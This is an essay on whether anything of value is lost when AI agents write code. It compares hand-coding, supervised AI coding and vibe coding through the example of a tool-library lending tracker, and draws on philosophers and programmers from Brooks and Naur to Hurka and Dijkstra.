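# Craft, agency and the value of making software when AI writes the code

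## Three ways of making software with AI

Designing and building a program may have value apart from the usefulness of the finished program. The maker may learn from the work, take satisfaction in doing it well, or get credit for it, and other people may later build on parts of it. For most of the history of computing, this value mattered little in practice, because anyone who wanted a new program had to write it or find somebody who would. Since early 2025, people have been able to describe a program in English and have an AI system write it. Some programmers see this as the loss of the part of the job they cared about, while others point to the people who can now make software for the first time.

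### From a request to a running program

A program starts as source code, which is text in a programming language such as Python or C that states exactly what the computer should do. A processor cannot execute that text directly. A compiler, itself a program, translates the source code into the processor's own instructions, and it stops with an error message wherever the text breaks the rules of the language. (Some languages use an interpreter instead, which translates while the program runs.)

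Take a neighbourhood tool library: a shed from which members borrow drills, ladders and sanders. A volunteer wants a lending tracker for it, a small website that records who has which tool and when it is due back. Somewhere in the tracker there has to be a rule for when a loan is late. In Python it might look like this:

```python
def is_overdue(loan, today):
    return loan.returned_on is None and today > loan.due_on
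```

This code counts a loan as overdue if the tool has no return date yet and today is later than the due date. Changing `>` to `>=` would make every unreturned tool overdue on the morning of the day it is due. Both versions are valid Python and run, but which one is correct depends on whether the library lets members keep a tool through the due date.

A coding agent consists of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and software that lets the model open files, change them and run commands. Suppose the volunteer types "make a website where members can borrow and return tools". The agent first looks through any existing files and drafts a plan: a list of tools, a list of members, a record of loans and a few pages. Then it writes the source code and runs it using a compiler or interpreter, as a human programmer would. It usually also runs tests, short programs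 that check for an expected result (a drill due on Friday should show as overdue on Saturday). If an error message comes back, the model uses it to write a correction, and the cycle repeats until the errors stop.

Running the code gives the agent a check that other kinds of AI writing lack. Simon Willison (2026), who blogs about programming with AI, made this point to the *New York Times Magazine* by comparing programmers with lawyers, who have no automatic way to catch an AI's inventions in a legal brief. But the check can miss decisions that the request left open. The volunteer didn't say how to treat the last day of a loan, so the agent will write `>` or `>=` without instruction, and a test written by the same agent will probably agree with its choice. She also didn't say how long a loan lasts, whether a member with an overdue ladder may borrow a second one, or who can see the members'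 phone numbers, but the finished code settles all of these.

### Who does what

If the volunteer works by hand-coding, writing the program herself without AI generating any of it, she meets these questions one at a time. For example, the library owns three identical drills, one with a cracked case. A single entry, "drill, quantity 3", is simpler to program, but then nobody can tell who had the cracked one. Three entries mean putting a label on each drill. She chooses the labels and writes the code for tools and members, fixing an error caused by a missing bracket. On Saturday she finds that every tool due that day shows in red, and after an hour of searching she traces the problem to a `>=` that should be `>`. The work is slow, and by the end she can explain why nearly every rule in the tracker is the way it is. Other people wrote the database that stores the loans and the code that serves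 the web pages, but she chose them.

In supervised AI coding, the agent writes the code while a person plans, reads, corrects and takes responsibility for it. The volunteer now starts with a specification, which states what the program must do: one entry per physical tool, seven-day loans, and loans overdue from the day after the due date. The agent returns a diff, a list of the lines it added and removed, and she reads it. She might notice that the loans page shows every member's phone number to any visitor, tell the agent to hide the numbers, and read the next diff. When something breaks, she describes the symptom and judges the agent's proposed fix.

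Reading an agent's code can take up much of the time the agent saves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms and estimates the effects of AI tools from differences in when the firms adopted them. Agents raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry through to finished software. Code reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. In a firm, a colleague of the person who instructed the agent often reviews the code, so two people share the supervision. The volunteer has to do both jobs or skip the review.

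Vibe coding means asking an AI for software in English and using the result without reading the code. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a post of 2 February 2025. He described accepting every change unread, pasting error messages back in without comment, and asking for random changes when a bug would not go away. He wrote that one could "forget that the code even exists", and thought the method good enough for throwaway weekend projects. A volunteer who works this way types her request, opens the site, clicks "borrow", pastes in an error, and asks for bigger buttons. She tests the tracker by using it. She will find the Saturday fault only if she happens to look on a Saturday, and she may never learn that strangers can see the phone numbers.

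People soon used the term more loosely than Karpathy had. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and defined vibe coding at two levels. In the minimum definition, the developer describes what is wanted mainly in natural language, and one or more language models write and revise the code as the developer steers with further messages. The stricter definition, Karpathy's, adds that the developer reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects it mainly by how it behaves. The minimum definition also covers a great deal of supervised AI coding. The strict one is more useful for asking what a maker contributes, because a person who reads the code can know and change things that a person who only watches the program run cannot.

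Few of the people researchers have watched at work fit the strict definition perfectly. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed five videos, about eight and a half hours in all, in which programmers who described themselves as vibe coding talked through what they were doing. These programmers skimmed the generated code, tried out the program, and sometimes edited by hand. Sarkar and Drosos call this distance from the code "material disengagement" and stress that it was selective, because the programmers decided when to return to the code. All of them knew how to program, so the videos cannot show what happens when someone is unable to do that.

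*Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that case. In the study, 19 university students each built a web application on Replit, a platform that produces software from written requests. Nine came from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced one. The students mostly tested and debugged, and they rarely opened the code. The advanced students looked at it a little more readily, and their requests much more often contained the details the AI needed. Some of this pattern surely comes from the platform, because Replit does not display code by default.

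The table sets out which activities stay with the person.

| Activity | Hand-coding | Supervised AI coding | Vibe coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking the problem down | Person | Person, often starting from the agent's draft plan | Mostly agent |
| Writing | Person | Agent, with occasional edits by hand | Agent |
| Debugging | Person | Agent proposes a fix, person judges it | Person reports the error, agent does the rest |
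| Reading | Person | Person | No one |
| Testing | Person | Both | Agent runs the code, person tries the product |
| Choosing | Person, down to small details | Person, for whatever she specifies or catches while reading | Person, for what shows on the screen |

The columns describe ways of working, so one person may use all three in an afternoon. The volunteer could vibe code the page that lists opening hours but read every line of the code that handles phone numbers.

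### How much code AI writes in late 2026

The best current figures for programmers in general come from JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey, run between May and July 2026, in which more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide estimated how they had produced the previous month's code at work. On average they attributed about 47% to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI help, and 27% to themselves without any. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) One in five wrote no code without AI. A companion post on the same survey (JetBrains, 2026) reported that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily.

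These averages hide a wide spread. JetBrains sorted the respondents into three groups by how they produce code:

- Agentic coders, about 31% of the sample, had agents write 84% of their code.
- AI-assisted coders, about 47%, left 40% to agents and wrote most of the remainder with AI help.
- Manual coders, about 23%, still wrote around three quarters of their code with no AI at all.

Senior developers were more likely than juniors to have AI write nearly all their code. Developers who work mainly in C or C++ wrote the largest share by hand, 38%.

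The manual coders match one of the three ways of working fairly well, but the agentic group does not. Respondents reported who wrote the code but not whether anyone read it, so the agentic group mixes careful supervisors with vibe coders in unknown proportions. The figures are also the respondents' own estimates and cover only professionals, not volunteers.

People can stay involved in making software even when AI writes most of the code, at least in a company that has them review the output. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing the output. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds that humans remain involved even as some components of AI research and development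 become automatic. The percentages don't show how much direction people gave each change, or whether it was the interesting kind.

### What a maker might lose

Arguments about these changes run together several things that a maker might have and then lose.

Craft satisfaction is the satisfaction of doing skilled work well, rather than of having the result. The volunteer may be pleased both that the shed finally has a working tracker and that she tracked down the `>=`, but only the second is craft satisfaction. An Apple engineer, whom Willison quotes from an anonymous interview with the *New York Times Magazine*, had this in mind when he called programming "fun and fulfilling and engaging" and complained that having the computer do the work "strips you of that".

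People have agency over a thing when it turns out as it does because of their choices. Agency comes in degrees, and a person can have it over some features and not others. If the volunteer wrote "seven-day loans" in her specification, the loan period reflects her agency under supervised AI coding as much as if she had typed the code, but not if she never thought about it and the agent's code happened to say fourteen days. Vibe coding can increase or reduce agency. Summarizing the videos that Sarkar and Drosos studied, Geng and colleagues note that the back-and-forth with the AI often took developers beyond their first idea, but that its speed could also lock them into a poor plan before they noticed.

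Authorship means being the person who can properly be credited with a work and its features. Psychological ownership is the feeling that a thing is "mine", whether or not one is its author, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. A person can have one without the other. A contractor who hand-codes the tracker for a fee is its author but may feel no attachment to it a month later. The volunteer who vibe coded hers over a weekend may feel strongly that it is hers but be unable to explain a single rule in it. Experiments that measure psychological ownership therefore don't establish who the author is.

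Flow is absorption in a task so deep that one loses track of time. Being in flow does not guarantee that the result is good or that the programmer deserves credit for it. Programmers may find flow while debugging, and there is no obvious reason they could not find it while directing an agent, although waiting for the agent to finish might break it.

### Three questions

The debate over whether something valuable is lost when AI writes the code involves three separate questions, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

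The first question is whether making software has any value beyond its product. Some of that value would be practical, such as what the volunteer learns or date-handling code that another tool library reuses. Making software might also be worth something for its own sake, which philosophers call final value. Someone who denies both will see the hour spent hunting for the `>=` as simply lost time.

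The second question is whether handing over the writing reduces that value. Someone can think that making matters a great deal and still say it doesn't, if what matters is working out what the tool library needs and most of the typing was only a means to an end. The answer depends largely on whether instructing an agent in English is a way of making the program, as writing for a compiler is, or is closer to ordering it from someone else. It may also depend on whether the volunteer reads the diffs.

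The third is whether the loss, if there is one, outweighs the gains. That depends on what would have happened otherwise. A programmer who would have enjoyed coding the tracker by hand gives up some of that satisfaction by vibe coding it. A volunteer who cannot program, and whose library would have kept using a paper notebook, loses no such satisfaction and gains a tracker with the bigger buttons she asked for. The gain and the loss may also fall to different people, as when an employer gets its software sooner but the engineer enjoys the work less.

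## Why making software might be worth doing for its own sake

Programmers were writing about what they got out of the work, apart from the finished program, decades before AI could do it for them. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system in the 1960s, asked in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why programming is fun and gave five answers. People enjoy making things, especially things they designed themselves. They like it when others find those things useful. They are fascinated by intricate moving parts and enjoy watching them run. They keep learning, because the task never quite repeats itself. Finally, they work in a medium that is very easy to shape and that Brooks thought only slightly removed from pure thought, yet the result prints pages and moves machines.

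Only some of these joys depend on writing the code. The tool library's volunteer would enjoy being useful however the tracker was made, as long as members liked it. Enjoying how the parts work together requires knowing what the parts are. Brooks also listed the woes of the craft, and most of them come from writing the code. Programmers have to work with a perfection that people aren't used to, they have to use other people's badly designed and poorly documented programs, and the last bugs take longer to find than the first. "Finding nitty little bugs is just work," he wrote. A programmer could read both lists and conclude that a coding agent takes over the woes and leaves most of the joys.

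Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, put more weight on beauty. In his Turing Award lecture, *Computer Programming as an Art* (1974), he said that his chief goal as a teacher was to help people write beautiful programs. He recalled the thrill of reading Stan Poley's program SOAP II in 1958 and finding it elegant compared with the heavy-handed code he had been studying. So readers as well as authors can find beauty in a program. For Knuth, a good program also works correctly, and people who know the language can read it and change it later.

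Knuth also noticed that programmers enjoy a result more when they have less to work with. The program he was proudest of was a compiler for a small computer with 4,096 words of memory. He didn't think this was a reason to refuse better equipment. Film-makers resisted sound in the 1920s because they were proud of conveying words without it, but by the 1970s none of them wanted to go back, since they knew they could make beautiful films with sound. Knuth recommended that programmers use restrictions as an exercise, by writing toy programs that push their abilities to the limit.

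The lecture also discusses "automatic programming", the attempt to build machines that write better programs than people do, given only a statement of the problem. Knuth doubted that anyone would completely succeed, but he called the research extremely important because whatever people learned from it about programming would improve programmers' artistry. He objected to tools, such as optimizing compilers, that changed a programmer's work without explaining what they had done, and he asked their designers to keep programmers "in the loop".

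Pleasure is a good reason to program, but it doesn't show much about the value of programming in particular. If hand-coding is valuable because it is enjoyable, a programmer who hated every minute of a project got nothing from it except the program, and one who would be just as happy gardening loses nothing by letting an agent write the code. Knuth seems to have been content with pleasure as a reason. He defended programs written purely for fun by quoting the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who counted anything that gives pleasure as useful. Anyone who thinks hand-coding has further value has to identify something programmers get from it whether or not they enjoy it.

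### Understanding as the main product

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build an understanding of how the program handles the problem, and that the source code is secondary.

For Naur, a program matches some activity in the world, such as lending tools, with operations on symbols that a computer can carry out. The activity changes, so somebody has to keep changing the program, and Naur counts this work as programming too. He then asks what people need to make those changes well.

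Two cases, which he knew from his own experience or from people directly involved, persuaded him that documents aren't enough. In one, a group he calls A had written a compiler, and a group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated source code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and A's personal advice. Even so, several of B's major proposals for adding the new features patched over the compiler's structure instead of using facilities it already had, which the documentation discussed at length. Members of A spotted this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. After about ten years, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

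The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed and repaired it had worked on it full time for years, starting when it was being designed. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they knew and from the annotated code, and they couldn't think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers at the sites where the system ran had documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the repair programmers solved easily.

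Naur says that group A and the repair programmers had a "theory", in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. In this sense, a person has a theory of something if she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur argues that a programmer's theory goes beyond any document in three ways. The programmer can explain which part of the world each part of the program corresponds to, and what the program leaves out. She can say why each part is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, she can see how the new demand resembles things the program already does.

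Most of the argument depends on this ability to see resemblances. If the tool library decides that a member may pass a drill straight to the next borrower, the volunteer could replace the first borrower's name with the second's, or she could record a return followed by a new loan. Both show the right name on the screen, but she gave each drill its own entry so that the library could tell who had the one with the cracked case, and replacing the name erases that history. She sees a hand-over as a return and a loan because she knows what the loan records are for. Naur holds that nobody can write down the criteria for recognizing such similarities, any more than for recognizing a face or a tune, and so no documentation can fully pass on the theory.

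Naur concluded from this that a program "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. This becomes apparent when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He also concluded that it is strictly impossible to rebuild a theory from documentation alone, and that a new team would usually do better to discard the code and solve the problem from scratch. He therefore wanted employers to stop treating programmers as replaceable parts and to give them a status like that of engineers and lawyers.

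Naur's evidence is two anecdotes about complicated systems, and he draws his lesson from them only for "certain kinds of large programs". His claim of strict impossibility now looks too strong, because coding agents regularly change programs that they know only from the files. Other AI systems recognize faces without anyone having stated the criteria, so even if Naur is right that nobody can write the rules down, it doesn't follow that only a person can do the job. Barn and Clark (2011) objected that a program may have several theories, and that people must be able to state a theory independently of the program, because otherwise they can't test whether it meets the requirements until someone has built the program, which is too late.

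Naur's argument still holds in one substantial respect. Building a program is one way to understand the part of the world it deals with, and a person can gain that understanding even if they dislike the work. This is also true of routine business code, which Knuth's praise fits worst. The person who wrote a payroll program knows why a part-time worker's holiday pay comes out as it does. Someone who supervises an agent may learn this too, but Naur would have doubted that reading is enough. He thought newcomers pick up a theory by working closely with people who have it and doing the work under guidance, much as people learn an instrument.

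Naur's argument does not show that making software is worth doing for its own sake, though. He wants programmers to have the theory because the program will decay without it. If an agent could keep the tracker in good order indefinitely, his argument would give the volunteer no reason to understand it.

### Useful things that are also good for their own sake

Philosophers traditionally contrasted intrinsic value with instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means to some end. Korsgaard, in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), argued that this contrast mixes up two questions. The first is whether people value a thing as an end or as a means, which separates final value from instrumental value. The second is where the value comes from. Intrinsic value comes from what a thing is like in itself, and extrinsic value comes from its relations to other things. Once these questions are separated,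 something can be good for its own sake because of its relations. Korsgaard's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) discusses, is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan that is good for its own sake because of the role it plays in people's lives.

In *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its usefulness. One of his examples is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen has done its job, but its existence may still be good because of the job it did.

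If Korsgaard and Kagan are right, an hour of coding can be a means to a lending tracker and also have some value of its own. It may even have that value partly because it leads to a tracker that people need. This would answer the argument that people write programs in order to have them, so the work can only be worth what the program is worth. Aristotle reasoned this way about activities that have a separate product.

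The frying pan and the pen show at most that this is possible. A sceptic can reply that people value the pan because they like looking at it, and the pen because it reminds them of the end of slavery, which they already value. Monroe Beardsley, developing a theme of the pragmatist John Dewey, rejected value for its own sake altogether, on the ground that nobody could know whether a thing had it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that something might have such value even if nobody could know it. That reply defends the concept but gives no reason to apply it to programming. Anyone who wants to apply it there has to say which feature of the work is supposed to be good.

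### Programming as a practice

One answer is that programming offers goods that people can't get anywhere else. In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from *After Virtue*, MacIntyre (1981) describes a practice as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards gain goods internal to the activity, and they extend human abilities and their ideas of what the activity is for.

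To explain internal goods, MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no interest in the game but wants candy. As long as the child plays only for candy, the child has reason to cheat whenever cheating would work. In time the child may come to want the internal goods of chess, which only chess and games like it can give, such as a certain kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. Candy, money and prestige are external goods because there are always other ways to get them.

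Programming as a whole fits the definition well. Knuth's thrill at SOAP II is an internal good, since nobody could have felt it without first learning to read that kind of code. Programmers have also extended their own standards. Knuth recalled that fifteen years before his 1974 lecture, they just fiddled with a program until they "knew" it worked and had no rigorous way even to express the idea that it was correct, but by 1974 they could in principle prove it.

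Routine code is harder to count as part of a practice. MacIntyre says that architecture and farming are practices but bricklaying and planting turnips are not. Writing the two lines that decide whether a loan is overdue seems a lot like planting turnips. The best reply is that a farmer who plants turnips is farming, and a volunteer who writes those lines while designing a tracker is likewise developing software. This reply works less well for an employee who turns one written instruction after another into code for a system whose design she never sees. On MacIntyre's account, then, whether someone writing routine business code shares in the goods of programming depends less on how dull the code is than on how the employer divides up the work.

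von Krogh, Haefliger and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots and Rainbows*, applied MacIntyre's idea to open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and redistribute. They reviewed 40 papers on why people contribute to it, often unpaid, and sorted the motives into ten groups. The research had a good deal to say about why people contribute at all, but much less about why they produce high-quality software or keep projects going. Von Krogh and colleagues suggested that developers do so partly because they work out standards of excellence together and then try to live up to them. This is a theory with propositions for other researchers to test. They also stressed that open-source projects differ from firms, which steer programmers through pay, careers and managers, so the theory may not carry over to most paid programming.

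In *The Craftsman* (2008), the sociologist Richard Sennett describes craftsmanship as the desire to do a job well for its own sake, and he treats the people who build the Linux operating system as craftsmen in the same sense as ancient potters. He admires how solving one problem in Linux keeps opening up others, so that people's skills keep growing in a community that shares its work. His idea of craft is wider than MacIntyre's idea of a practice, and he writes at length about bricks, so the two lines of overdue code can count as craft too. But Sennett is describing a motive, and someone can want to do a job well for its own sake even when the job isn't worth doing.

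### Why difficulty might be good

Other philosophers think the value lies in overcoming difficulty. This sounds odd, because people generally try to avoid difficulty, and the volunteer would have avoided the hour she spent on the `>=` if she could.

In *Featured Philosop-her*, a summary of her book *Achievement*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product may be worthless in itself. Nobody benefits much from having someone stand on top of Everest, but the first ascent was still a great achievement. It would not have been one if it had been made by helicopter. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence condition excludes hopelessly confused efforts but leaves room for luck, as in the development of penicillin.

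Bradford explains why achievements are good by appealing to perfectionism, the theory that a good human life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities. Reason is one of these, and competent work exercises it. Bradford adds the will. Difficulty is good because doing something difficult takes a lot of will. On her account, the work can therefore be valuable even for the programmer who hates it, since its value doesn't depend on enjoyment, and an unpleasant bug might well take more will to fix than a pleasant one.

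Bradford's teacher Thomas Hurka gives a different explanation, which he works out for games. In *Games and the Good* (2006), he and Tasioulas disagree about why games are worth playing, and Hurka's argument rests on difficulty. He borrows his account of games from Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole, and she could do that more easily by carrying it there. The rules forbid this, and she accepts them willingly because without them there would be no game. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is also using an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, since he would much rather have the machine.

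Hurka treats achievement as the practical counterpart of knowledge. In knowledge a person's mind matches the world, and in achievement she makes the world match her mind, in both cases by more than luck. More complicated achievements are better, and he offers a deliberately artificial way of counting this. Give every goal that a person achieves one unit of value, plus one for each further goal that she achieved as a means to it. Suppose that the volunteer wants a working tracker. For that she needs a correct list of loans and a correct list of late tools. The list of loans requires an entry for each tool and a record of members, and the list of late tools requires a stored due date and a rule for lateness. The four goals at the bottom are worth one unit each, the two lists are worth three each, and the tracker is worth seven:

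4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 7 = 17

Seven unrelated goals would be worth only seven units. Under the model, if the tracker failed at the last moment through bad luck, its seven units would be lost and ten would remain.

On Hurka's view, difficulty is therefore valuable mainly because of the structure that makes a task difficult, so he and Bradford disagree about drudgery. Typing out forty nearly identical web forms takes effort, so on Bradford's account it is worth at least a little. Hurka allows that goals of the same repetitive type may add almost nothing, which seems more plausible for a good deal of routine business code. An account that rests on effort also has the awkward consequence that a beginner who spends three exhausting hours on a bug may achieve more than an expert who fixes it just as well in five minutes. Bradford can reply that reason and the product count as well as the will, but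 the expert's ease still lowers the value of her achievement.

Hurka adds a second source of value. If difficulty is good, then loving an activity because it is difficult is also good, just as it is good to be pleased by another person's happiness. A programmer who chooses a hard problem for its own sake has both goods, while one who takes it on reluctantly has only the value of the difficulty, so the work still has value without enjoyment, but less. Difficulty can't make up for a bad aim. For readers who doubt that genocide could be any better for being hard to carry out, Hurka offers the weaker claim that difficulty adds value only to activities with good or neutral aims. On that view, the difficulty of writing ingenious malware would add no value.

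### Whether it is only pleasure or status

All of these accounts rely on people's admiration for skilled work, and a sceptic may think this admiration has a simpler explanation. Perhaps programmers enjoy programming and have come to describe that enjoyment in grander terms.

Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games*, replies that fun doesn't explain why people admire those who excel at a game, spend years getting better at it, or feel proud of how they played. He also uses Robert Nozick's thought experiment of an experience machine, which stimulates people's brains to give them the pleasure of any activity they choose. Someone on the machine may think she is curing cancer when she is doing nothing. If her life lacks something, then actually doing things matters as well as enjoying the feeling of doing them. A committed hedonist, who thinks only pleasure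 is good, will deny that it lacks anything, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

Philosophers who agree that games have value of their own disagree about whether that value comes from achievement. Tasioulas argues against Hurka that the main good in games is play, and that achievement in a game has value only because playing is already worthwhile. *Games and the Good Life* argues that neither view is quite right and looks for an account that draws on both. If Tasioulas is right, hand-coding is at its best as a kind of play, and a weekend project has a better claim to value than a payroll system due on Friday. Hurka's account can favour the payroll system if it is complicated enough.

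The other suspicion is that programmers may have mistaken their status for a value in the work, because for decades few people could program and employers paid them well. If so, their sense of loss should fade once the skill is no longer scarce. Bradford's best evidence against this explanation comes from hobbies. People bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and they take up carpentry, though none of these skills is rare or brings much prestige. She takes what people choose to do in their leisure time as a sign of what they think is worth doing for itself. But hobbyists do admire each other, so her evidence weakens the status explanation but doesn't rule it out.

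Hurka's position is more vulnerable, because he thinks widespread admiration for an excellence rests on a judgement that the excellence is good. He admits he is unsure why people admire the physical side of weightlifting and boxing but not of pie-eating contests, and wonders whether it is just that weightlifting and boxing are old enough to have traditions. If accidents of history can decide what people admire, admiration is weak evidence of value. Naur's argument is the least vulnerable, because the volunteer can explain why her tracker treats a hand-over as a return and a new loan whether or not anybody is impressed.

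### Difficulty that a tool could remove

Until recently, anyone who wanted a new program had to face most of the difficulty of programming. Someone who has an agent but codes by hand now chooses much of that difficulty, which makes her less like a farmer without a machine and more like a golfer. Suits would have seen nothing wrong with that. He imagines a utopia in which people can have anything they want instantly, and argues that they would eventually go back to doing things the hard way. One character could order houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill.

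The obvious objection is that this makes too many things valuable. Washing clothes with a washboard is harder than using a machine, and hardly anyone has a reason to do it. Bradford accepts that it would be an achievement, but replies that difficulty is only one good among many and that people usually have more valuable achievements to pursue with the time. Her reply is sensible, but it supports only a modest claim for coding by hand. If an agent saves the volunteer two weekends and she spends them teaching members to repair their own tools, which is also difficult, she may well have spent the time better. Knuth's remark about sound films supports a similar conclusion, since a programmer with better tools can attempt programs that used to be out of reach.

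Hurka has a further reason to think that optional difficulty is worth less. He argues that an achievement is better in itself when it also produces something good, and so he ranks Nelson Mandela's achievements above a chess champion's. The inhabitants of Suits's utopia could farm, but they would miss the good of feeding people, because anyone could get the same food by pushing a button. By this argument, the tool library's tracker had a value when coded by hand in 2020 that the same tracker coded by hand in 2026 may lack. In 2020 the library would have kept using its paper notebook if the volunteer hadn't done the work. If an agent can now produce an equally good tracker in an afternoon, her work is still difficult, and she may love it more purely because she chose it, but the library no longer depends on it. On this view, coding agents can make hand-coding less valuable even for people who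 never use them.

How much an agent takes away from the programmer depends on what counts as the product. An agent can supply the tracker, but it can't give the volunteer an understanding of it. If Naur is right that this understanding is the main thing programmers make, then by coding the tracker by hand she still produces something the library wouldn't otherwise have.

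## Whether instructing an AI in English counts as making

The volunteer loses less by handing the coding to an agent if describing a program in English is a way of making it. Many programmers think it is, and they usually cite the history of programming languages.

### From assembler to English

The first programmers wrote machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes, or assembly language, which gives those instructions short names. In the 1950s, languages such as Fortran and COBOL let people write something closer to algebra or English, which a compiler translated into machine code. Loukides (2022), in *On Technique*, recalls that some programmers resisted these languages because they thought a programmer needed to understand the machine. Almost no one works in machine code or assembly now, and few people would say that the compiler wrote a C programmer's program.

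On the continuity argument, English is the next step up from high-level programming languages. In *LLMs are compilers*, Vivek Haldar argues that a language model translates English into a high-level language just as a compiler translates C++ into assembly, and that nobody today thinks people should program in assembly. He quotes Karpathy's January 2023 post that the hottest new programming language was English. Other languages work too. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a woman with no programming background who built an app for managing school trips from a specification she wrote in Romanian.

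Hanselman (2026), in *Is the craft dead?*, makes a more cautious comparison. A Microsoft employee who has programmed professionally for 35 years, he likens AI-assisted coding to the move from assembler to C, but also to syntax highlighting, editors that suggest the next word, and pasting in answers from Stack Overflow. Only the move to C brought a new language. All of these changes saved labour, but Hanselman thinks that labour was never the hard part. Typing speed no longer limits programmers, but fitting the parts into a coherent system still takes taste and judgement. He compares programmers to interior designers, who still have a job to do when the furniture changes. He may concede more than he intended here, since interior designers don't claim to have made the furniture.

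Every earlier step in this history also took choices away from programmers. Someone writing C rarely chooses which of the processor's registers holds a number, or where in memory her instructions go, but she is still the author of her program. So giving up some choices can't be enough to show that a person has stopped making the thing, and it must matter which choices she gives up.

### Dijkstra's objection

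The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the idea of programming in ordinary language decades before anyone could do it. *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (Dijkstra, 1979) begins by disputing the belief that formal notation is what makes programming hard, and that a machine that accepted plain Dutch or English would take over some of the work people do. Dijkstra replies that communicating across an interface is itself work, and that changing the interface can leave both the person and the machine with more to do.

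More broadly, he argues that formal notation helps people think. Only a few simple rules govern how a formal text can be manipulated, and they exclude a great deal of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native languages. He therefore calls formal notation a privilege and not a burden. He says Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, while modern Europe avoided this because Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole designed good symbols. Schoolchildren can now do what once took a genius. In his view, ordinary language feels natural because it makes it easy to say things whose nonsense isn't obvious.

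Suppose the volunteer tells her agent that a member with a late tool can't borrow anything else, and also that any member may pass a tool straight to the next borrower. These rules conflict if the next borrower has a late ladder at home. In English, she could hold both for months without noticing. If she writes the hand-over code herself, she has to decide whether it checks for late tools. Python wouldn't report the conflict, so the notation doesn't exclude nonsense in quite the way Dijkstra described. She finds the conflict because she has to write down every step.

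Dijkstra guessed that making such an interface usable might take a few thousand years, but people with no training now get working programs from a paragraph of English. He also gives his history of mathematics in a single sentence, without evidence. Still, his point about thinking doesn't depend on whether the machine can handle English instructions. If an agent handles vague instructions well, the person who wrote them is less likely to notice that they were vague.

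Gabriella Gonzalez, in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), applies Dijkstra's argument to coding agents. Her example is Symphony, a program from OpenAI for coordinating such agents. OpenAI published it with a specification and invited people to have an agent build their own version in any language. Gonzalez found that much of the specification was code in disguise. It lists the database fields one by one, and it gives the delay before a retry as a formula:

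delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum delay)

The document is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own program, but it still left too much unspecified. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on the trivial test task of creating an empty repository.

A newer agent might well pass that test, and a single attempt by one sceptic is weak evidence about reliability. Her observation about the document is harder to dismiss. A specification precise enough to determine a program resembles a program and takes the same care to write. Gonzalez means this as a criticism of the people selling agents, but it also supports the prompt writer's claim to be programming. If a sufficiently detailed specification is code, then whoever writes one is programming, whether in English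 or in Romanian. The continuity argument would then be true of some prompts, but not of "make a website where members can borrow and return tools".

### What a compiler leaves open

Compilers also have some freedom. In *On Making* (2026), Brian Hall, who writes programming guides under the name Beej, gives the example of division by seven. A C programmer simply writes the division, and the compiler replaces it with a clever series of instructions that relies on somebody else's deep knowledge of the processor. Two compilers may produce different instructions from the same source, but the definition of C fixes the answer, and a compiler that produces a different one has a bug. Except in a few cases that the definition leaves open, the compiler chooses only how the machine computes the result that the programmer has specified.

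No such definition exists for English. The volunteer's request didn't specify whether a loan is late on its last day, so even a model that never made a mistake would have to write either `>` or `>=`. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) summarizes Meske and colleagues' account of the change as a shift from deterministic instruction to probabilistic inference. But probability is only a small part of the change. A company could set up a model to return identical code for identical requests, and the volunteer would still not have chosen the `>`.

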